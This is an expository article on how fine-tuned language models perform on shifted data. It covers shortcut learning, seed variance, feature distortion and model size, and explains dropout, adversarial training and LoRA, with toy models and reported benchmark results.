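# Dropout, adversarial training and data augmentation in fine-tuned language models: do they improve performance on shifted data?

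## Fine-tuning and distribution shift

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pre-trained language model on labelled examples of one task. For example, someone can take a model pre-trained on billions of words of general text, train it on a few thousand labelled reviews, and within hours have a classifier that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The classifier usually scores well on new reviews from the same collection but often does much worse on text from elsewhere. Researchers call data from the same source as the fine-tuning data in-distribution (ID), and data from a different distribution out-of-distribution (OOD).

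Three families of methods aim to improve performance on shifted data. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, adversarial training adds worst-case noise to the inputs, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. Most of the original experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used classifiers with at most a few hundred million weights, which are small compared with the generative models of 2026.

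### The tasks

Three tasks recur in those experiments. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a text is positive or negative. For example, "No reason to watch it." is negative. In paraphrase detection, it decides whether two texts mean the same, as "How do I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" roughly do. In natural language inference, it decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", which entails the hypothesis "There are some animals outdoors". Some datasets merge contradiction and neutral into one label, "not entailment".

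*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gathers nine English language-understanding tasks into one benchmark with a public leaderboard. It includes the sentiment set SST-2 (67,000 training examples), the paraphrase set QQP (364,000) and two inference sets, MNLI (393,000) and RTE (2,500).

### One sentence through a transformer

The models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses the half of that architecture that reads text. Its smaller version, BERT-base, is the example here.

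A tokeniser splits a sentence such as "No reason to watch it." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000 entries, and places a special classification token in front. The model looks up a vector for each token, then adds a second vector for the token's position and a third that marks which of two input texts the token belongs to. The sum, a vector of 768 numbers, is the token's embedding.

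The embeddings then pass through twelve layers. Each layer begins with self-attention, which lets every token draw on every other. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "reason", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sentence, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. For all tokens at once:

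$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Twelve such "heads" run in parallel in each layer. A small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector, so a layer revises the vector rather than replacing it. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state of "reason" can encode that "No" came before it.

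For classification, BERT uses the final hidden state $h$ of the classification token. A classifier head, a matrix $W$ with one row per label, turns $h$ into label probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$. For example, the probabilities might be 0.9 for negative and 0.1 for positive.

### Two measures of error

Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the correct label is "negative", the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and about 2.30 when the model gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training computes how the average loss over a small batch of examples would change with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss, and repeats.

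Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions over the labels, $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{y}p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. For $p=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and $q=(0.6,\,0.4)$ it is about 0.23; with the two swapped it is about 0.31, so the order matters. Cross-entropy is the special case in which $p$ puts all its probability on the correct label. KL divergence needs no label, so a training method can run the model on an example and on an altered copy, and penalise the divergence between the two predictions. This penalty is called a consistency loss. *HiddenCut* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021), for example, adds one to the ordinary cross-entropy.

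### Three ways to fine-tune

The standard way to fine-tune BERT is to add a classifier head with random starting weights, then train the head and all 110 million pre-trained weights together. For two labels, the head adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Devlin and colleagues used batches of 32 examples and three passes over the data, and picked the learning rate (the size of each step) on a separate development set. The larger BERT model sometimes trained badly on small datasets, so they restarted it with a different data order and different starting weights for the head, and kept the best run. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Its effect on results was clear from the beginning, and it makes every later claim of a small improvement harder to assess.

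RoBERTa, a version of BERT pre-trained for longer on more text, became a common base for robustness experiments. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the model for up to ten passes with batches of 16 or 32, stopped early when the development score stopped improving, and reported the median of five seeds. They kept the pre-training dropout rate of 0.1, which means that a random tenth of the units are set to zero at each step. Vanilla fine-tuning, the baseline that later methods try to beat, therefore usually includes some dropout, and experiments on dropout typically compare this small amount with a larger amount or another kind.

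A second way to fine-tune a classifier reuses the head from pre-training, so no new weights have to be learned from scratch. BERT is pre-trained to predict hidden tokens in a text, so it already has a head that scores every word in its vocabulary. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) turns classification into the same task. To classify the sentiment of a review, the method appends "It was ___." and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. For natural language inference, the blank goes between the premise and the hypothesis, and the candidates are "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". The loss is still cross-entropy.

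When there is very little data, fine-tuning a model to predict a label word in a prompt works better than adding a new classification head. With 16 examples per label, the larger RoBERTa model reached 92.7% accuracy on SST-2 with a prompt and 81.4% with a new head. On SNLI, an inference dataset, the figures were 77.2% and 48.4%. When Gao and colleagues swapped the two label words for SST-2, so that "terrible" stood for positive, accuracy fell to 83.2%. Much of the benefit evidently came from what the model already knew about the words. All of these scores are in-distribution.

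The third way, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, changes which weights move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pre-trained matrix $W_0$ and learn only a correction to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the pre-trained model. For a 768 × 768 matrix and $r=8$, the correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has 589,824. In RoBERTa-base, the smaller RoBERTa, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights instead of 125 million and scored 87.5% on MNLI, compared with 87.6% for full fine-tuning.

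LoRA's saving matters most for large generative models, which generate their answer one token at a time and are trained on the cross-entropy summed over the answer's tokens. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes exponential growth in the literature on the method. LoRA does not guarantee better performance on shifted data, but later experiments on large models often use it for fine-tuning.

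### 125 million weights, 2,500 examples

RoBERTa-base has about 125 million weights, roughly 15 million more than BERT-base because of its larger vocabulary. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so the model has about 50,000 adjustable weights for each labelled pair. A model with far more weights than the data can determine is over-parameterised. Many settings of its weights fit the training set perfectly but give different predictions on other inputs. A model overfits when training produces a setting that fits the training examples but does notably worse on new ones from the same source. A regulariser is anything added to training to prevent this, such as dropout or a penalty on large weights.

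Chen and colleagues also blame OOD failures on the mismatch between the number of weights and the amount of data. They argue that this mismatch leaves much of the network's information unused and makes the fine-tuned model likely to rely on spurious patterns. The ratio alone is not enough to support that argument. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode much about language and moves them for a few hundred or a few thousand steps, so it cannot reach most of the settings that would fit the data. MNLI also has more than 150 times as many examples as RTE, yet models that do well on MNLI's test set still fail badly on some other inference data.

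### The gap as a difference of two risks

The risk of a model $f$ on a distribution $P$ is its expected loss on an example drawn from $P$:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Vanilla fine-tuning minimises the average loss on the training examples, $\hat R(f)$, and hopes that the risk follows. If $P$ is the source of the fine-tuning data and $Q$ is some other distribution, the ID–OOD gap is $R_Q(f)-R_P(f)$. When the loss simply counts errors, that is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. The risk on the shifted data then splits into three parts:

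$$R_Q(f)=\hat R(f)+\big[R_P(f)-\hat R(f)\big]+\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is ordinary overfitting, and the second is the ID–OOD gap. A regulariser that shrinks the first may lower OOD risk without changing the second. Much of the dispute over these methods is about which bracket they shrink.

The gap between ID and OOD performance is also easy to misread. Chen and colleagues report that RoBERTa-base scores 87.6% on MNLI and 67.8% on HANS, an inference set designed so that guessing from word overlap fails. The gap is 19.8 points, but MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so random guessing scores about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS. Relative to chance, the model falls from 54 points above to 18. The datasets can also differ in difficulty. On GLUE-X, a cross-domain version of GLUE, Yang and colleagues report an average of 74.6% for the best model and only 80.1% for humans,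 so a model that matched human readers would still score well below 100%. Finally, a method can narrow the gap by making the model worse on ID data, so the quantity that matters to a user is the OOD risk itself.

### Domain shift, challenge sets and attacks

The term "out-of-distribution" covers several situations. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) unites them under one definition, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the correct way to label an input stays the same.

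Under domain shift, the source, topic or style of the text changes, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is used on book reviews. The drop in accuracy can be small. For example, BERT-base scored 84.6% on the MNLI test section with genres from the training data and 83.4% on the section with genres absent from it.

A challenge set is built so that a shortcut (a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general) gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which introduced the HANS challenge set, pairs the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. On items of this type, where word overlap points to the wrong label, BERT and three other models trained on MNLI mostly scored below 10%,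 with chance at 50%.

In an adversarial attack, an algorithm searches for a small edit that changes the model's prediction but would not change a person's. A typical edit swaps two letters, turning "place" into "plcae". Unlike a challenge set, which is the same for every model, an attack usually depends on the model being tested. Researchers often score an attack by the share of attempts that succeed.

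The kinds of shift overlap. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes OOD benchmarks as tests of natural shifts, yet lists among them a sentiment dataset built with adversarial methods. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) measures adversarial and OOD robustness on separate benchmarks, but has to assume that its OOD data lie outside what the models were trained on. It is easier to tell what is out of distribution for a fine-tuned classifier, because the term is relative to the fine-tuning set, which is known. The distinctions still matter for judging a method, because Li and colleagues cite cases where a technique that helps against one kind of shift also helps against another, and cases where it hurts.

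### Adversarial and domain-adversarial training

Two unrelated methods carry the word "adversarial". Adversarial training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulate it, replaces the ordinary risk with a worst case:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, an inner search finds, for each example, the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most within a set $S$ of permitted small changes. An outer step then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed example. Mądry and colleagues worked on images. Because words are discrete, the versions for language models usually add $\delta$ to the embeddings.

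*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) adds a second classifier to the network, trained to predict from the hidden features whether a text comes from the training domain or the target domain. A "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of this classifier's error signal as it passes back into the rest of the network, so the layers below learn to make the domains indistinguishable. The method involves no noise, but unlike perturbation methods, it needs unlabelled text from the target domain. It rests on a bound that limits target error by the error on the source data, a measure of how far apart the two domains are, and the error of the best single classifier for both. If no classifier does well on both domains, the bound does not guarantee low target error.

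*Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer* (Vernikos, Margatina and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to BERT by minimising the task loss minus $\lambda$ times the domain loss. On RTE, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.8% with legal text as the second domain and fell to 62.5% with mathematics questions, but the baseline's standard deviation over five runs was about 3 points. Gains on the other three tasks were more consistent. All the scores come from GLUE's own validation sets, so they are evidence about overfitting but don't measure performance on shifted data.

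## Why fine-tuned models fail on shifted data

Researchers have proposed four main causes of the ID–OOD gap. The model may learn shortcuts, many different solutions may fit the training data equally well, fine-tuning may distort features learned in pre-training, and it may leave useful information in the hidden states unused. A model with only two weights is enough to show how these causes overlap.

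### A toy model with two features

Suppose that each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and that the model sees just two features of the text. The meaning feature $m$ records what the task is really about, such as whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The shortcut $s$ records something that usually goes with it, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score:

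$$f=w_m m+w_s s$$

The predicted label is the sign of the score, and training minimises the squared difference between the score and a target of $2y$. In the training data both features always equal $y$, so the score is $(w_m+w_s)\,y$, and any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. In the shifted data $m$ still equals $y$, but the shortcut equals $-y$, so the score becomes $(w_m-w_s)\,y$.

| Weights $(w_m, w_s)$ | Score in training | Score when the shortcut flips | Result on shifted data |
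|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | $2y$ | $-2y$ | always wrong |
| (1, 1) | $2y$ | 0 | undecided |
| (2, 0) | $2y$ | $2y$ | always right |

These three models score the same on an ID test set, because both features equal $y$ there too. Which one training finds depends on the starting weights. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adds the same amount to both weights at every step here, because both affect the loss in the same way. Starting from (0, 0) therefore leads to (1, 1). Starting from (1, 0) leads to (1.5, 0.5), which gets the shifted data right, while starting from (0, 1) leads to (0.5, 1.5), which gets the shifted data wrong.

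### Shortcuts and the examples that contradict them

Real datasets contain many features like $s$. Li and colleagues note that in natural language inference data, words such as "no" and "never" predict "contradiction" because annotators wrote many contradictions by negating the premise. In reading comprehension, a model can answer a "when" question by picking out a date. Word overlap between the two sentences predicts "entailment" in MNLI and "paraphrase" in QQP.

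Shortcuts can also lower the error on ID data, so choosing the model with the best development score does not exclude models that rely on them. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that a class of regression models has a trade-off between test loss and dependence on the spurious feature.

In the toy model the shortcut never fails during training, but shortcuts in real datasets have exceptions. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports that MNLI's training set has 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, less than 0.2% of the total. QQP's training set has 247 pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, less than 0.1% of the total.

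Tu and colleagues removed MNLI's non-entailment pairs in order of word overlap, highest first, before fine-tuning. When the removals reached 6.4%, most of the pre-trained models scored close to chance on HANS, the challenge set on which guessing from word overlap fails, and did no better than models without pre-training. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. The experiment suggests that pre-training helps a model learn from rare exceptions to a pattern, but helps little when the training set has none.

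The toy model shows why exceptions help and why they help slowly. Let the shortcut fail in a share $p$ of the training examples. The average loss is then

$$(1-p)(w_m+w_s-2)^2+p\,(w_m-w_s-2)^2$$

Now only the weights (2, 0) bring the loss to zero, however small $p$ is. But gradient descent corrects the sum of the weights at a rate proportional to $1-p$ and their difference at a rate proportional to $p$. If the shortcut fails in 1% of the examples, the difference takes 99 times as long to correct. Meanwhile, the loss on ID data is already close to zero, so training looks nearly finished.

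BERT-base showed the same pattern. Its ID accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes over the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the exceptions took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Trained for up to 20 passes, BERT-base reached 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. Early stopping on ID accuracy can therefore end training before the model has learned from the exceptions.

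Models need more exceptions to learn a harder pattern. PAWS is a challenge set of sentence pairs that share their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" After fine-tuning on QQP, BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, about the same as a BERT without pre-training (40.6%). But on HANS, pre-training had raised accuracy from 49.9% to between 62.5% and 77.1%. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, all models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

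RoBERTa-base also did best on the type of HANS item that is most common among the exceptions in its training data. In about 85% of MNLI's 727 exceptions, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. The model scored 88.5% on HANS items of this type, compared with 63.9% on items whose hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise and 70.0% on items whose hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase from it.

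Tu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the exceptions. Fine-tuning BERT-base on QQP together with several related datasets raised its PAWS score from 36.1% to 45.9%. Deleting 228 exceptions from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%, whereas deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Most of the gain from the extra data therefore depended on fewer than one in a thousand of the QQP examples. Any method meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts has to use exceptions like these or create new ones.

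### One hundred BERTs

Models trained on the same data, with the same exceptions, can still behave very differently on shifted data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the classifier head and the order of the examples. Any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the ID labels on average, but the runs differed widely on HANS items where the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

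| Test items | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Added phrase ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

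McCoy and colleagues attribute the spread to many local minima, which are settings of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. If many of these minima are equally attractive, the one a run reaches depends on chance. The toy model also has many possible solutions, but they lie along one continuous line, while the BERT runs appear to be more separated. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs that did well on the word-overlap items and those that failed lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

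The random seed determines how far a run departs from the shortcut, but something in the data or the model makes all runs favour it. All 100 runs failed on the passive, and even the best run scored only 55% across all the non-entailed word-overlap items, where chance is 50%. If the training data left the choice of rule entirely open, some runs should have done well everywhere.

The pre-training seed also matters. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small transformers on geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their starting weights and data order. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all from the Americas or all from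 the rest of the world, and the OOD test mixed the two groups.

The final pre-training losses were within 5% of each other, yet OOD accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. The median ID accuracy was 89%, so ID accuracy did little to reveal the poor OOD performance. The fine-tuning seed had a much smaller effect, except in models on the border between success and failure. BERT-base on HANS may be such a borderline case, which would reconcile this result with that of the 100 BERTs, but neither experiment tests that.

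Yang and Park intervened on the hidden states to find out what the successful models had in common. Feeding a model the true coordinates of the cities raised its out-of-distribution accuracy from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left its accuracy at 17%. Training a poor model to match a good model's hidden states raised its accuracy to about 28%, but training it to match the good model's predictions did not help. The difference in accuracy therefore came from how the models represented the cities internally.

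They also fine-tuned Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pre-training runs per size, on facts about invented people and places. The OOD questions required the model to combine two facts it had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the runs with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% across those with 410 million. Combining facts is a narrower kind of shift than a change of domain, and the models are small, but the spread in accuracy shows that the pre-training seed can matter in real language models as well.

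### A random head and distorted features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that starting fine-tuning with a random classifier head on top of good pre-trained weights damages features that would have worked on shifted data. While the head is still wrong, training changes the layers below it to compensate. Those changes suit the fine-tuning data, but the features of other inputs don't change to match.

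The toy model needs one more weight to show this. The model now computes a hidden feature, $h=b_m m+b_s s$, then multiplies it by a head $v$ to get the score. Suppose pre-training has produced the ideal feature, $(b_m,b_s)=(1,0)$, which gives the shortcut zero weight. The ideal head is then $v=2$.

Linear probing, which trains only the head, reaches exactly that value. Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ changes the head and the feature together. Because $m$ and $s$ are equal in the training data, every step adds the same amount to $b_m$ and $b_s$, so the feature starts to depend on the shortcut. With very small steps, training ends at $v\approx1.09$ and $(b_m,b_s)\approx(1.42,\,0.42)$, which gives overall weights of about (1.54, 0.46). The model still fits the training data perfectly, but when the shortcut flips, its score is $1.09y$ instead of $2y$. It loses almost half of its margin, even though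 it started from a feature that ignored the shortcut.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with more weights than the data can determine. The result holds when the pre-trained features are good and the shifted inputs vary in directions that the training inputs do not cover. The OOD error of fine-tuning then stays above a fixed bound throughout training, so early stopping cannot remove it. A small learning rate cannot either, because the proof already assumes infinitely small steps. As the pre-trained features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning.

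Their experiments agree with the theory. On image datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy ID and 59.3% OOD, while linear probing averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. Linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifted test sets, and the two exceptions were built to resemble the training data closely. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the OOD test data to decide when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% OOD, against 67.1% for linear probing. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features by an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, a modest difference in the predicted direction. An obvious remedy is to train the head alone before fine-tuning the whole model.

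None of the ten test sets contains text, so the evidence for language models is indirect. Among Yang and Park's 278 synthetic models, those whose weights changed more during fine-tuning tended to do worse on out-of-distribution data, with a correlation of −0.40. Penalizing changes to the hidden states raised the score of the weakest 160-million-weight Pythia model from 22.2% to between 24.4% and 29.1%. These results suggest that preserving pre-trained features can help with text, but they do not show that the random head is the cause of the problem.

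The theory seems to conflict with the finding that longer fine-tuning improves BERT's accuracy on HANS, since longer training gives the features more time to change. But the training data differ between the two settings. MNLI has examples that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, so further training can correct the model's use of it. In the setting that Kumar and colleagues analyse, no training example covers the directions in which the shifted inputs differ, so further training cannot correct the error.

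### Unused hidden information

Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves some information unused because self-attention gives the hidden states of related words overlapping content. A model can then reach a low training loss using only a few frequent features. In their view, ordinary dropout does little to change this because the model can recover a missing unit from its neighbours.

They cite earlier studies that found redundancy in transformers, but they do not test whether redundancy causes OOD failure. In the toy model, whether it does depends on which feature the model duplicates. Suppose the hidden state holds three copies of the shortcut and one of the meaning feature. Starting from zero, gradient descent gives each of the four inputs a weight of 0.5. When the shortcut flips, the score is $0.5y-1.5y=-y$, so the model is wrong. If the hidden state instead holds three copies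 of the meaning feature and one of the shortcut, the score after the flip is $+y$, so the model is right.

Redundancy therefore does harm when shortcuts are easier to find in the hidden states than the meaning is. This cause is hard to separate from shortcut learning, since a model with weights (0, 2) also leaves $m$ unused. The practical difference is that redundancy might be fixed without new examples. If the hidden states already contain the information, hiding the dominant features during training could force the model to use the others.

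### Does a model fail because it has too many weights?

Models can fail on shifted data without being over-parameterised, though over-parameterisation is often presented as the root of all these problems. The toy model has only two weights and can have any number of training examples, yet it can still fail completely when the shortcut flips, because the two features never disagree in its training data.

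Extra weights can nevertheless weaken the effect of such an example. When a model with weights (0, 2) meets one exception to the shortcut, its score is $-2y$ instead of $2y$. A model with only two weights has to move them towards (2, 0) to fix this. A larger model can instead memorise the example by adding a weight of $4y$ to a feature unique to it, and keep the shortcut.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found evidence of such memorisation in image classifiers. In one of their datasets, waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The researchers gave the rare combinations extra weight in the loss and measured each model's error on the combination it classified worst. The lowest such error was 26.6% among small models and 42.4% among models large enough to fit the training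 set perfectly.

In simulations, increasing model size no longer hurt performance when the rare and common groups were equally large, or when the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise. The harm therefore depended on the data as well as the model. It also depended on training that gave rare groups extra weight. Under ordinary training, which vanilla fine-tuning uses, Sagawa and colleagues found poor results on the worst group at every model size.

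Later experiments under ordinary training do not support the idea that larger language models do worse. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained BERT models of different sizes on MNLI and measured accuracy on the group of examples where each model did worst. Larger models did better on that group with pre-training and no worse without it. Tu and colleagues likewise found that BERT-large scored 71.4% on HANS, compared with 62.5% for BERT-base, although BERT-large has three times as many weights and was fine-tuned on the same data.

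Better OOD accuracy does not always mean a smaller ID–OOD gap. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models and better pre-training raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MNLI, but the difference between the two stayed the same. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared models under domain shift on seven datasets, for example by training on short professional film reviews and testing on long amateur ones. Larger versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT did not have smaller ID–OOD gaps than the smaller versions.

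Pre-training made a larger difference. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are, the score of an LSTM, an older type of network, fell by more than 35% on shifted data, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. RoBERTa was also more robust than BERT-large, and one of the main differences is that RoBERTa was pre-trained on about ten times as much text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that GloVe, an older method for learning word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion, yet BERT was more robust.

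More pre-training is not always better either. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Models on Out-of-distribution Generalization* finds that out-of-distribution performance improves only when the model and the pre-training dataset grow together. It also finds that fine-tuning needs a small learning rate. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) shows that, past some point, further pre-training can make a model adapt less well. Its theory predicts the most damage when the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched, and regularising the fine-tuning may not prevent this damage.

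Given these experiments, over-parameterisation alone is a poor explanation for why fine-tuned models fail on shifted data. It gives a model room to memorise the exceptions, but whether the model does so depends on its pre-training, the balance of the data and the training objective.

### Larger generative models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT-type classifiers. But in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of generative models, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion weights. They used LoRA and at most 128 labelled examples. They also kept the word-prediction head from pre-training, so no randomly initialised head could distort the pre-trained features. They trained on one natural language inference dataset and tested on seven others, using two labels, so chance accuracy was 50%.

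Each model did well on some of the shifted test sets and badly on at least one. After training on 128 examples from the natural language inference dataset SNLI, OPT with 30 billion parameters scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, but 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS. The largest OLMo2 model scored higher on HANS (66.7%) and PAWS (69.6%), but scored 60.7% on a set of science questions where OPT scored 76.8%. Larger models did not always do better. OLMo2 with 13 billion parameters scored lower than the 7-billion version after training on either of the two training sets, on both in-distribution and shifted test data.

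These results show that a model can fail on shifted data even without a randomly initialized head. They do not refute the theory of distorted features, because LoRA still changes the hidden states and Boglioni and colleagues did not compare LoRA with a frozen model. A set of 128 training examples may also contain no exceptions to a shortcut for the model to learn from.

Unlike BERT, generative models can also use in-context learning, in which the user puts labelled examples into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with fine-tuning on artificial languages defined by formal grammars. At least in this artificial setting, fine-tuning did better only on ID data, meaning strings from the language it was trained on. When the researchers changed more and more of the grammar's rules, the two methods performed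 almost equally.

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests models on a more practical task, grading other models' answers. When the only available training data came from another domain, using a large model without fine-tuning was the better choice. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on such data brought its grades for conciseness and readability slightly closer to the reference grades, but agreement fell on most other criteria, including factual accuracy.

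## Dropout: switching off random units

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Co-adaptation means a unit is useful only in combination with particular other units. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned pre-trained speech-recognition networks with and without dropout. Dropout consistently gave lower error and removed the need for early stopping. Those networks needed about 200 passes over the data, whereas BERT is usually fine-tuned for about three.

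*Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) cites a second early intuition, that dropout approximates the combined predictions of exponentially many networks. Each choice of which units to drop defines a smaller network, and all these networks share one set of weights.

### The mask and the rescaling

Let $h$ be a vector of unit values and let $p$ be the dropout rate, the probability of dropping a unit. For each unit, training draws a random number $m_j$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. These numbers form the mask. The network then replaces $h_j$ with

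$$\tilde h_j=\frac{m_j}{1-p}\,h_j$$

and computes the loss and the weight updates as usual. Dividing by $1-p$ keeps the average value of each unit unchanged. With $p=0.1$, the surviving units grow by a factor of 1.11, so the values (0.9, −1.8, 0.45) become (1.0, 0, 0.5) if the mask removes the second unit.

At test time the network uses all its units, with no mask and no rescaling. The original version of dropout left the surviving units' values unchanged during training and multiplied the weights by $1-p$ at test time (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019, *Mixout*). Rescaling during training makes the test-time step unnecessary.

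Each forward pass normally draws a new mask. *FreeLB* (2019), an adversarial training method, instead keeps the same mask through every step of its search for a perturbation.

BERT applies dropout to the embeddings and to the attention weights, where dropping a weight cuts the link between two tokens in one attention head. Within each layer, it also applies dropout to the outputs of self-attention and the feed-forward network before adding them to the incoming vector. It applies dropout once more to the input to the classifier head. The usual rate is 0.1, which removes about 77 of the 768 units in a hidden state.

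### A penalty on large weights

For a linear model with squared loss, the average effect of dropout has an exact formula. Let the score be $f=\sum_j w_j x_j$ and the target $t$. With dropout on the inputs, the score becomes $\tilde f=\sum_j w_j x_j m_j/(1-p)$. Its mean is still $f$. The factor $m_j/(1-p)$ has variance $p(1-p)/(1-p)^2=p/(1-p)$, and the variances of the terms add up because the masks are independent. The expected squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance:

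$$\mathbb{E}\big[(t-\tilde f)^2\big]=(t-f)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

Dropout therefore adds a penalty on large weights, with each weight's penalty scaled by the size of the feature it multiplies. Because the penalty squares the weights, it is twice as large for one weight of 2 as for two weights of 1. There is no such exact formula for a deep network with cross-entropy loss, but Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some quadratic.

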